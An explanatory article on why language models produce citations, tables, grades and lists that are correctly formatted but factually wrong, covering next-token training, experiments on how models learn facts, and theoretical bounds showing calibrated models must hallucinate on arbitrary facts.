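# Why language models get the format right and the facts wrong in citations, tables, grades and lists

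## What does it mean for an output to look right and be wrong?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Besides ordinary prose, they produce text in fixed formats, such as references, tables, marks for essays, and lists of people with their scores. Researchers call a model's statement a hallucination when it is plausible but either false or not supported by its source. In fixed formats, hallucinations typically have the right brackets, headings and order of entries, but a wrong year, page number or name.

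Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, describes how OpenAI's GPT-4.1 responded when asked for recent academic papers on RFM analysis, a way of sorting customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned a citation with four authors, a title, a journal and a full set of numbers, all in the requested order. The article does not exist, but its title begins with the same words as a real paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee (2005), *RFM and CLV* (CLV stands for customer lifetime value). Niimi traced other parts of the citation to other works.

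| Field | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, P.; Raghunathan, B.; Sciandra, R.; Sikora, J. | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan wrote a real marketing paper in 2007 with Vijay Mahajan. Both initials are wrong. Niimi names no source for Sciandra and Sikora. |
| Year | 2010 | Invented |
| Title, first part | "RFM and CLV" | The paper by Fader and colleagues |
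| Title, second part | "Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | Invented. The real title continues "Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis". |
| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | A real journal, plus one comma |
| Volume, issue, pages | 12(1), 1–10 | Invented. The issue exists, the article does not. |

A marketing scholar could easily miss the problem with this reference. Two of the surnames belong to people who publish in the field, the journal suits the subject, and the invented half of the title has the same "Using … for …" construction as the real one. The numbers are also consistent with each other, since volume 12 of that journal began in July 2010. Nothing in the reference shows that the article is invented, but someone who opened the issue would find a real article starting on page 10, within the page range given for the invented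 one.

### How a model writes

A model reads and writes tokens, which may be words, parts of words, a few digits or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is a fixed set of tokens, roughly ten thousand to a few hundred thousand in most models. For any text, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example that continues the words "So long and thanks for" using a vocabulary of only four tokens. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

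Developers can adjust the probability of each token being chosen. Dividing the scores by a temperature below one makes the leading token more likely. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* why this helps. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model will build everything after it on that token.

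Sampling settings such as top-p do a lot to keep a citation well formed but rather little to make its volume number correct. If the model spreads its probability over a dozen possible volume numbers, top-p keeps most of them as candidates, and all of them are equally well formed. Always choosing the most likely token would remove the randomness, but the model would then repeat the same guess every time.

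The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Textbooks such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) call this the chain rule:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the text. In the marketing reference, one factor is the probability of "12" after the journal's name, and another is the probability of an opening bracket after "12". The symbols on the right-hand side stand only for tokens, not for a library catalogue entry or any other fact about the world. High probability therefore means "typical, not correct", in Aboulalaâ's phrase, and a false reference made of likely tokens can be more probable than a true one made of unlikely tokens.

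The probabilities themselves come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the network over an enormous corpus and compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually comes next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token, averaged over the text:

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

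If the next word is "all" and the network gave it a probability of 0.44, the penalty at that position is about 0.82; at a probability of 0.08, it would be about 2.53. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the average penalty. The loss is the chain-rule formula with a logarithm, a minus sign and an average, and it has no term for truth either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text also carries no labels marking statements as true or false.

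Language models learn facts indirectly, by learning to predict text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf". A network predicts the last two words better if its weights encode who wrote the book. Training favours the true continuation where the corpus repeats a fact and mostly gets it right, but it also favours falsehoods that people commonly repeat. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes the training objective as one that "carries no prior toward truth", and points to tests in which models reproduce popular misconceptions.

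Post-training turns the pretrained network into an assistant. Developers first continue the same next-token training on examples of instructions with good responses. They then typically show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train the model towards the preferred kind. Aboulalaâ writes the ideal result of this preference step as a reshaping of the earlier probabilities:

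$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the request, $y$ is a possible answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before the step, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is a number that sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. Answers with a higher reward become more probable and the others less probable. Accuracy can affect $r$, but only to the extent that the person or program assigning the reward checks for it. A rater who likes complete references and does not look them up rewards real and invented ones equally.

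### Format and fields

The format of an output is whatever stays the same in every output of its kind, such as the brackets around an issue number, the column headings of a standard report, or the order of author, year and title. A field is a place in the format that one particular fact must fill. A model can learn the format of a reference from any of the many references in its corpus, but the page range of one article appears only where someone cites that article in full.

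For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, as day and month, and only if it knew. Three attempts gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are in the requested format, but all three are wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. OpenAI's article on the paper explains that spelling and matching brackets stop being a problem as models grow because they follow consistent patterns, whereas a pet's birthday follows no pattern.

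The way models respond to worked examples in a prompt hints at the same separation between form and correctness. Jurafsky and Martin report that such examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the form of the answer. Even examples with wrong answers can improve a model's performance.

Format and field are less distinct than the definitions suggest, because fields constrain each other. The marketing journal published seventeen volumes, but a reference dated 2010 can only belong to volume 11 or 12. A model that has learned which volumes go with which years can fill in a believable number without any record of the article, so agreement among the fields is weak evidence that a reference is real.

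### Two yardsticks for an error

When a user asks a question without supplying a document, the model answers from its parametric memory, which is whatever it can recall from its weights. An error here is a false claim about the world, and finding it requires an outside record, such as a catalogue or register. The errors in Kalai's birthday and the marketing reference are both of this kind.

When the user supplies a document, the output has to agree with it. Kalai and colleagues give a minimal example in which the prompt contains everything needed to answer. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the correct answer is 1. A summary that misstates a figure from the report it is summarizing makes the same kind of error with a longer text.

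The usual technical names for the two can mislead, because papers define them differently. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) call any addition that the source does not contain an extrinsic hallucination, even if it is true. Their example is an answer that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. If that date is accurate, as it may well be, it is a hallucination under the survey's definition but not under Kalai and colleagues'. The survey's stricter definition makes sense for someone checking a summary of a company's accounts, since a true figure from elsewhere still misrepresents what the accounts contain.

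Errors also differ in how much of the entry is real. The marketing reference is a fabricated citation because the work it cites doesn't exist. A corrupted citation refers to a real work but gets one or more fields wrong. In an example from Niimi's study, GPT-4.1 cited *Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention*, a 2022 paper on neural network design, with the correct title, first author and year, but made up the co-authors, venue, volume and pages. A reader can still find that paper by searching for its title, while a search for the marketing article will turn up nothing, or perhaps the paper by Fader and colleagues.

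Later models still produce both sorts. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) reports a similar test on GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and Niimi notes that references to non-existent works persisted in a sample of 1,000 records. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5, without access to search, for 20 references to accompany each of 1,000 papers. At low reasoning effort, 78.3% of the references matched a record in a bibliographic database, compared with 84.8% at high effort. Another 8.45% at high effort were possible matches, and 6.76% had no acceptable match. Databases have gaps, so the lack of a match does not prove that a work doesn't exist.

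Mobini and colleagues counted a reference as a match if it had a closely similar title, a roughly similar author list and the right surname for the first author. They didn't count year, journal or page numbers, so a citation with errors in those fields could still pass as verified. The 84.8% is therefore the share of references that point to a real work, and the share with every field correct could be much lower.

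### Four kinds of output

Citations are the best-studied case, partly because anyone with a catalogue can check them. Tables, grades and lists also divide into format and fields, but the errors differ, as do the ways a reader could notice them.

In a table, the row and column labels determine what each cell must hold. Suppose a company's report lists revenue of 389 million in 2023 and 412 million in 2024, and a model's table shows 412 million under 2023. The number has the right unit, is a believable size, and appears in the source, but it belongs under 2024.

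A grade can be a single token. Jurafsky and Martin show how a model can classify "I like Jackie Chan" by comparing the probability of "positive" as the next word with that of "negative", and a model can produce a mark out of ten in the same way. Suppose a marking scheme allows at most 4 for an essay without sources, and the model gives such an essay 7 with a fluent paragraph of reasons. Because there is no catalogue of correct grades, the 7 has to be checked against the scheme or the judgement of experienced examiners, who do not always agree with each other.

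A list of names with numbers adds the problem of binding, which means keeping track of which number belongs to which name. If the source has Rossi at 71 and Chen at 64, and the output swaps the two numbers, a spot check that looks for each name and number separately would find them all in the source and miss the error.

### What "prioritise" would have to mean

The pretraining loss has only one quantity in it, with no separate terms for fluency and factual correctness. These errors are usually explained by saying that models put sounding right ahead of being right. Alansari and Luqman write that language models "prioritize coherence and fluency over factual correctness", and Niimi similarly writes that models favour plausibility. This is fine as shorthand, but taken literally it describes a system with two aims that sacrifices one for the other.

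A model literally ranks coherence above accuracy only if the correct value was available inside it and it produced a more usual or smoother continuation instead. Showing that this happened requires evidence about the cause of the error, because a wrong page number could also arise in other ways. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but the request didn't elicit it. It may have attached the right number to the wrong name. Post-training may have rewarded a full answer over an empty field. The required format may also have left no room for a blank, which can happen with constrained decoding too, where software rules out every token that would break the required form.

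## Why do models learn the format before the facts?

Pretraining penalizes a page number and a bracket equally if the model gave them the same probability. Models still learn to write well-formed references long before they learn the facts that belong in them, mainly because the format appears in every reference in the corpus, while most facts appear only a handful of times.

### What each reference trains

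Researchers call the pretraining penalty the cross-entropy loss. Suppose that the token at a certain kind of position varies from text to text with probabilities $p(v)$, and that the model predicts $q(v)$. Its average loss there is

$$H(p,q)=-\sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 q(v)$$

With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, and a model that gives the actual token a probability of one half has a loss of one bit. The average loss is lowest when $q$ equals $p$, and that minimum is the entropy of $p$, which measures how unpredictable the token is. In a citation style that puts the issue number in brackets, the token after a volume number is almost always an opening bracket. The entropy there is close to zero, so a model can bring its loss almost to zero without any information about the article. Page numbers stay unpredictable unless the model has learned the pages of that particular article.

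At each position, training pushes the score of token $v$ up or down in proportion to

$$\mathbf{1}[v=w]-q(v)$$

where $w$ is the token that actually came next, and the first term is 1 for that token and 0 for every other. Imagine a corpus with ten million references in one style, four of which cite the same little-known article. The opening bracket after a volume number gets ten million pushes in the same direction, which fade only as its probability nears one. The article's page range gets four. Between those four come millions of references with other page ranges, and they alter the same weights.

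Models tend to learn frequent, regular patterns first, and formats are usually both frequent and regular. But Paris probably appears as the capital of France more often in the training data than a minor journal's house style does, so a model could well learn that fact before that format.

### A birthday in bits

Suppose a model has to complete "Ana Ruiz was born on" with a month and a day, each one token from a vocabulary of 32,000. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of about 15 bits per token, or 30 for the date. Once it has learned that a month and a day come next, and that all 365 dates are about equally common, its loss is $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits.

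| What the model does | Loss on the birthday | Valid date? | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads probability over all tokens | 29.9 bits | Almost never | Almost never |
| Spreads probability over all dates | 8.5 bits | Always | 1 in 365 |
| Puts 90% on the right date | 0.15 bits | Always | 9 in 10 |
| Puts 90% on one wrong date | 11.8 bits | Always | 1 in 3,640 |

Learning the date format lowers the loss from 30 to 8.5 bits for everyone at once. Learning Ana Ruiz's birthday removes most of the remaining 8.5 bits, but only for her. In a population of 64,000, that lowers the average loss by about 0.00013 bits, and the model needs 64,000 separate such improvements to learn every birthday. It writes a valid date both before and after learning a birthday, so a reader can't tell from a single answer whether the model has learned that birthday.

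### An experiment with invented people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this process in a model small enough to train many times. They invented a population, by default 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. Their software drew each attribute at random from a list, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. It then filled in sentence templates to write biographies, with one sentence per attribute in random order. The name and the kind of attribute always come before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", so a model that had learned all the facts could predict every value.

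Each attribute had 25 templates. For each person, the researchers kept five of them for testing, so a model could not pass by repeating a memorised sentence. The model had 8 layers and 44 million parameters (weights), not counting those that convert tokens into numbers. It saw about 32 biographies of each person over 16,000 training steps.

Zucchet and colleagues calculated a "no knowledge" baseline to tell learned facts from good guesses. It is the loss of an ideal model that knows how each attribute's values are distributed but knows nothing about any individual, and it equals the entropy of that distribution. The baseline is 7.6 bits for 200 equally likely universities and about 16.2 bits for a birth date with a year between 1900 and 2100. Averaged over the six attributes, it is about 9.8 bits. A model can get below the baseline only by learning something about particular people.

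Training went through three phases. In the first, which was very short, the loss fell to the baseline. In the second, it stayed there, on a plateau, with accuracy near zero. The model filled in real cities and universities but assigned them to people almost at random. In the third, the loss dropped below the baseline as the model learned which details belonged to which person. The same phases appeared when the researchers changed the learning rate, batch size or model size, and even when they replaced attention, the part of the network that moves information between words, with a different mechanism.

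The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. One explanation is that the same person has to appear several times in the training data before there is enough evidence that Shanghai is linked to James Frida Zhu and is not another random draw from the list of cities. With twice as many people, each one appears half as often.

### How a transformer stores and recalls a fact

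A second explanation concerns the machinery of recall. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Feed-forward layers process each position separately and hold much of what the model has memorised. Zucchet and colleagues summarise earlier research on how the two work together when a model completes a sentence about a person:

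1. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the name at the position of its last token.
2. Feed-forward layers respond to that combined name like a database responding to a key, and add stored information about the person at the same position.
3. A late attention layer picks out the piece that fits the kind of attribute in question, and carries it to the position where the answer starts.

Until the third step works, an error in the predicted city mostly adjusts how the network treats irrelevant words, and very little of the correction reaches the name. Zucchet and colleagues therefore suspected that the plateau is the time the model takes to build this circuit. To test this, they trained a reference model and saved copies during training. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, but replaced its attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one)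 with those a saved copy produced for the same text. When the saved copy came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

Learning was slower with the reference model's attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000, very early in training, than with those of an untrained network. At that point, the reference model attends mostly to phrases such as "is a native of", which are enough to choose a plausible city, and less to the name. So in this setting, learning the format first temporarily slowed the learning of facts.

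Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, found the same plateau in a similar experiment and explain it by frequency. Template words recur in everyone's biography, so the network learns what to predict from them early, when it has barely begun to learn what to predict from the names. They also found that repetition helps much more when the wording varies. After training on one biography per person, Pythia-160M, a small research model, got the first token of an attribute right 96% of the time in the original wording but only 15% in new wording. With five differently worded biographies per person, it scored 95% on both, but it completed the whole value correctly only 81% of the time in new wording.

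### When some people appear more often than others

Real corpora mention some people very often and most people rarely. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by giving the person ranked $i$ a probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha=0$ treats everyone equally and $\alpha=1$ is highly unequal. The plateau was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. Seeing a small group of people often lets the network build the recall circuit sooner, and the circuit then works for everyone else. After the plateau, though, the model learns the rarest people most slowly.

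In another run, 8,000 "celebrities" out of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest, in roughly 89 biographies each compared with 11. At the end of training, the model's answers all had the same form, but it was confident and correct about the celebrities and right only about half the time about the others.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can also rely on frequency when it hasn't learned a fact. When asked questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger, a model with 163 million parameters tended early in training to pick whichever country it had seen more often. It then tended to pick whichever came first or last in the question, and only later the larger one. The preference for frequently seen countries weakened when the countries appeared more evenly in the training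 data. With natural frequencies, some bias towards well-known names remained at the end of training.

### Confident errors about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their model on 16,000 people it had never seen. For these people, the model could do no better than spread its probability over all possible values, which would give a loss equal to the baseline. Shortly after the plateau, as the model began to learn the people in its training data, its loss on the unseen people rose above the baseline. This means the model was putting too much probability on particular wrong values, like the model in the table that gives 90% to one wrong date.

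A model on the plateau guesses, but it gives each city about the right probability. Once it has a working recall circuit, that circuit also returns answers for names that are not stored. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that similar names may sit close together in the feed-forward memory, which would make a new name hard to tell from a stored one, though they did not test this. Gradually adding new people during training did not change the result significantly, even though the model incurs the high penalty at least once for each new person. The model was still less confident about unfamiliar people than about those it had learned.

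### What new facts do to old ones

Developers can train a model further on facts it lacks, which is called fine-tuning, but this can make it worse at recalling facts it has already learned. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, its performance on the original 64,000 people collapsed within a few hundred steps, by which point it had learned very little about the new ones. It eventually learned them, but adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in old biographies reduced the final damage but didn't prevent the initial drop.

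The attention patterns barely changed during this, which suggests the corruption happened in the feed-forward layers. To check, the researchers trained a tiny network with one hidden layer and no attention on 8,192 arbitrary key-value pairs. Training it on new pairs corrupted the old ones in the same way. By contrast, when they fine-tuned the language model on people who had appeared only rarely in its earlier training data, accuracy on those people rose from 50% to nearly 70%, with no comparable collapse elsewhere.

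Wang and colleagues measured similar damage after training two models on biographies of 20,000 new people. First-token accuracy on the original people fell from 95% to 9% in Pythia-160M and to 25% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. When original biographies made up a tenth of the new training text, the Qwen model kept 94% accuracy.

The same thing happens with real facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 16,000 questions, half of which it could already answer reliably. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on other familiar facts peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the unfamiliar answers, and that accuracy fell to 78%. There was no such fall when the researchers left out the unfamiliar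 questions.

They also separated format from facts by restricting which layers could change. When only the attention layers could change, the model learned the format and kept 93% of the familiar facts, but learned only 1% of the new ones. When only the feed-forward layers could change, it learned 94% of the new facts but forgot as many old ones as in ordinary fine-tuning. The model seems to forget old facts because the new ones overlap with them. Teaching it that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece caused errors about real cities such as Milan, while using random strings of characters in place of city names did almost no harm.

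### From small models to large ones

A 44-million-parameter model trained only on short biographies is very different from a commercial chatbot. Real text is messier, and it contains facts that a model can partly infer from other facts, whereas the attributes in the biographies were invented to make this impossible. But several groups have tracked larger models through pretraining, using checkpoints (copies of the model that developers save during training), and found much the same order.

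*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed nine models, from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through 91 simple tasks. The models learned to copy first, then to perform simple operations on strings of letters and find facts in a supplied passage. Simple world knowledge came later. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Grammar also comes early. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo 2 scored above 80% on a wide-ranging grammar test within 25 billion tokens. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found that well-formed prose appeared between 5 and 13 billion tokens, while scores on tests of world knowledge did not show the same jump.

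In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found that as models of up to 12 billion parameters trained, their predictions first reflected how common each word is, then which pairs of words are common, then which longer and longer sequences are. Most of a citation's punctuation depends on the last few tokens, whereas a page number depends on a title and author further back, so learning in this order would also lead models to get the format right first.

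*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tracks how a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, learned facts across 40 early checkpoints. The model reached 80% accuracy after roughly 105 billion tokens on questions whose answer is a place or another general category, such as a country's capital. It took about 290 billion tokens to do so on questions whose answer is a person's name, such as a film's director. By then, the right name was usually among the model's ten most likely answers, even when it wasn't first. The researchers attribute the slower learning of names to the training data, which contains more prominent people than prominent places.

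The plateau carries over to finished commercial models less well than the order of learning does. Zucchet and colleagues explain the plateau as the time a network needs to build its recall circuit. Such a model can answer millions of factual questions, so it must have built that circuit long ago. Its errors about obscure articles need another explanation, most likely that those articles appeared too few times in its training data. Facts in a real corpus also differ enormously in frequency, so a large model can have learned some thoroughly while it is still guessing at others from the general distribution. Chan and colleagues found their phases again in OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they also report that not every phase appears for every task and model size.

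In large-scale pretraining, models lose facts as well as gain them. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that each encounter with a fact raises its probability a little, and that forgetting then erodes the gain. A fact that appears too rarely may therefore not accumulate probability. The overall loss can fail to reflect this forgetting at all. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter Llama model that trained on the same new documents 100 times. Its predictions of the text improved and then levelled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

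Frontier developers don't publish their training data, so researchers have to use public attention as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models for S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did best on the share index, which gets the most coverage, and worst on the lottery, and generally did better on recent years than on older ones. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found that recall of scholarly references rises with model size and topic frequency.

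Davidson and colleagues also found that eight smaller models they trained on invented facts learned to recognise correct statements before they learned to produce them. GPT 5.4 shows the same gap on basketball scores from around 2013. When asked for a score, it was right half the time. When the researchers supplied a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones.

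## Must a model make errors on facts that follow no pattern?

Pretraining on a finite corpus leads a model to make errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if every sentence in the corpus is true. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that if a model's probabilities match those of its training text, its error rate on these facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in that text. A model can get below this rate by declining to answer more often than the text does.

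Kalai and Vempala call facts that follow no pattern arbitrary. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. No rule connects that lunch to anything else in the corpus, so a model that hasn't seen the sentence can only guess. By contrast, "572 < 120523" is a systematic fact, because anyone who has learned the rule for comparing numbers can check it without seeing it written down. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make errors on systematic facts.

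### Sorting valid text from errors

In Davidson and colleagues' basketball test, GPT 5.4 was better at recognising a correct score than at producing one. Kalai and colleagues proved an inequality that relates a model's ability to recognise correct answers to its ability to produce them, and Kalai and Vempala's result is a special case of it.

All plausible texts fall into either a set $V$ of valid texts or a set $E$ of errors, each with at least one falsehood. A model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in $E$. If the texts are statements of one person's birthday, $V$ contains the one with the correct date and $E$ contains the other 364.

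The "Is-It-Valid" task is to label a text as valid or as an error. Half of the test items come from the same source as the training data, which the researchers assume to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random from $E$. Any language model can do this task, since it assigns a probability to every text. It labels a text valid if that probability is above $1/|E|$, and otherwise labels it an error. The share of items it labels wrongly is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, and

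$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, so $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more erroneous texts than valid ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The texts to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$ make up some share of what it writes and some share of the text it was meant to imitate, and $\delta$ is the difference between the two shares.

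The table works this out for three models that have to give one person's birthday.

| What the model does | $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ | $\delta$ | Lowest error rate the inequality allows | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all 365 dates the same probability | 0.500 | 0 | 99.725% | 99.726% |
| Puts 90% on one wrong date and spreads the rest evenly | 0.501 | 0.9 | 10% | 99.97% |
| Puts 90% on the right date and spreads the rest evenly | 0 | 0.1 | 0% | 10% |

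For the model that spreads its probability evenly, the two sides of the inequality are almost equal. The overconfident model in the second row is wrong even more often, but the inequality guarantees only that its error rate is at least 10%, because $\delta$ is so large. Poor calibration therefore weakens the guarantee without necessarily reducing the errors.

### Why the inequality holds

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above the threshold, the labelling mistakes are erroneous texts that the model labels valid. Each one makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test items, but the model writes it with probability greater than $1/|E|$, so these texts add at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

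Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the model labels as errors. Valid texts make up half of the test, so twice this part of $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the training distribution that lies below the threshold. The share of the model's output below the threshold differs from that by at most $\delta$. Valid texts below the threshold make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output, since there are only $|V|$ valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Everything else the model writes below the threshold is an error. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

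This only matters if $\delta$ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 90% of a model's output but only 70% of the training distribution. Shrinking the probabilities of those texts by the same small factor, and raising the rest to compensate, would then lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is exactly the slope of the loss with respect to this factor, so a model at a minimum of the loss has $\delta=0$ as long as its network can make such an adjustment. This is a weak form of calibration, since even a model that gives every possible text the same probability satisfies it.

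Some evidence suggests that real pretrained models are calibrated. OpenAI found that after pretraining, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was correct, but that they matched less well after reinforcement learning. But Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns the probabilities of whole facts, regardless of how a model words them. They acknowledge that measuring this kind of calibration takes too much computation for many models.

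The proof uses only the probabilities of complete texts, so the inequality holds for any system that learns to imitate the distribution of its training text, whether or not it is a transformer or writes one word at a time. Invented facts are popularly explained by a model writing an opening such as "Adam Kalai was born on" and then having no true way to finish it, which may happen, but the proof does not depend on it.

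### From the corpus to an error rate

Suppose a corpus doesn't contain a certain person's birthday. If birthdays follow no pattern, nothing in training depends on the true date, so we can treat it as drawn at random after training. However the model labels the 365 dates, it will on average do no better than a coin flip on that person. Doubling this error rate of one half gives one, so $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is at least about the share of birthday statements that concern people whose birthdays the corpus lacks.

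The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from a source is one the corpus doesn't contain. Nobody can count facts that are not in the corpus, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this probability, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If we remove one statement at random from the corpus, the chance that the rest of the corpus doesn't contain it is exactly the share of statements that appear only once, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate. The next statement from the same source should be new about as often.

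In symbols, suppose that person $i$ accounts for a proportion $q_i$ of all birthday statements. Then the expected values are

$$\text{singleton rate}=\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N-1},\qquad \text{missing mass}=\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N}$$

and they differ by at most $1/N$.

Suppose that of every 1,000 birthday statements in a very large corpus, 200 concern people whose birthday appears only once, and the other 800 concern 100 people whose birthdays appear eight times each. The singleton rate is 20%, because it is a share of statements, even though two-thirds of the people have a birthday that appears only once. About 20% of new birthday statements would concern somebody whose birthday isn't in the corpus. A calibrated model would guess these dates and get nearly all of them wrong, for an overall error rate of about 20%.

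The errors counted in this calculation are about people who don't appear in the corpus at all. The singletons are used only to estimate how many such people there are, and a model could remember every singleton perfectly without contradicting the theorem. The 20% figure also depends on users asking about people in the same proportions as the corpus mentions them. The model would do worse on a quiz about obscure people and better on one about celebrities.

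The full theorem includes some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where sr is the singleton rate and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20%, $\delta=0$ and a billion birthday statements, the lowest possible error rate is 18.9%. With a million statements, the theorem guarantees only 7.7%. "At least 20%" is thus a fair approximation only for very large collections of facts. The bound can't be made much stronger in general, because Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20%. It memorises every date in the corpus and picks dates at random for everyone else.

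The 20% is an illustration, since the researchers did not count birthdays in a real corpus. Kalai and Vempala also make simplifying assumptions. They assume that each document contains at most one fact, that there are far more possible falsehoods than facts, and that every statement missing from the corpus is equally likely to be true. Errors in real training data would probably raise the error rate. But real facts often have weak patterns, and a model could make fewer errors about the lunches of someone who eats the same thing every day. Kalai and Vempala also suggest that documents with several facts might reduce errors in ways their model doesn't capture.

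The definition of an error is crude for long outputs, because a biography counts as one error whether it has one wrong date or ten. Kalai and colleagues say it would be natural to measure degrees of hallucination instead.

### Adding "I don't know"

Kalai and Vempala's original model did not include abstention. Kalai and colleagues added "I don't know" as a valid answer to every question and left abstentions out of the singleton count. A model that always abstains makes no errors, and the theorem accounts for this through $\delta$. If the training text answers 80% of birthday questions with a date and the other 20% with "I don't know", such a model has a $\delta$ of 0.8, and the lower bound drops to zero or below.

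Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the same work, that adding plenty of abstentions to the pretraining corpus would not be enough to fix the problem. A calibrated model abstains about as often as the writers of its training text did. But when those writers said "I don't know", it was usually because they didn't know something, which is a poor guide to what the model will fail to learn.

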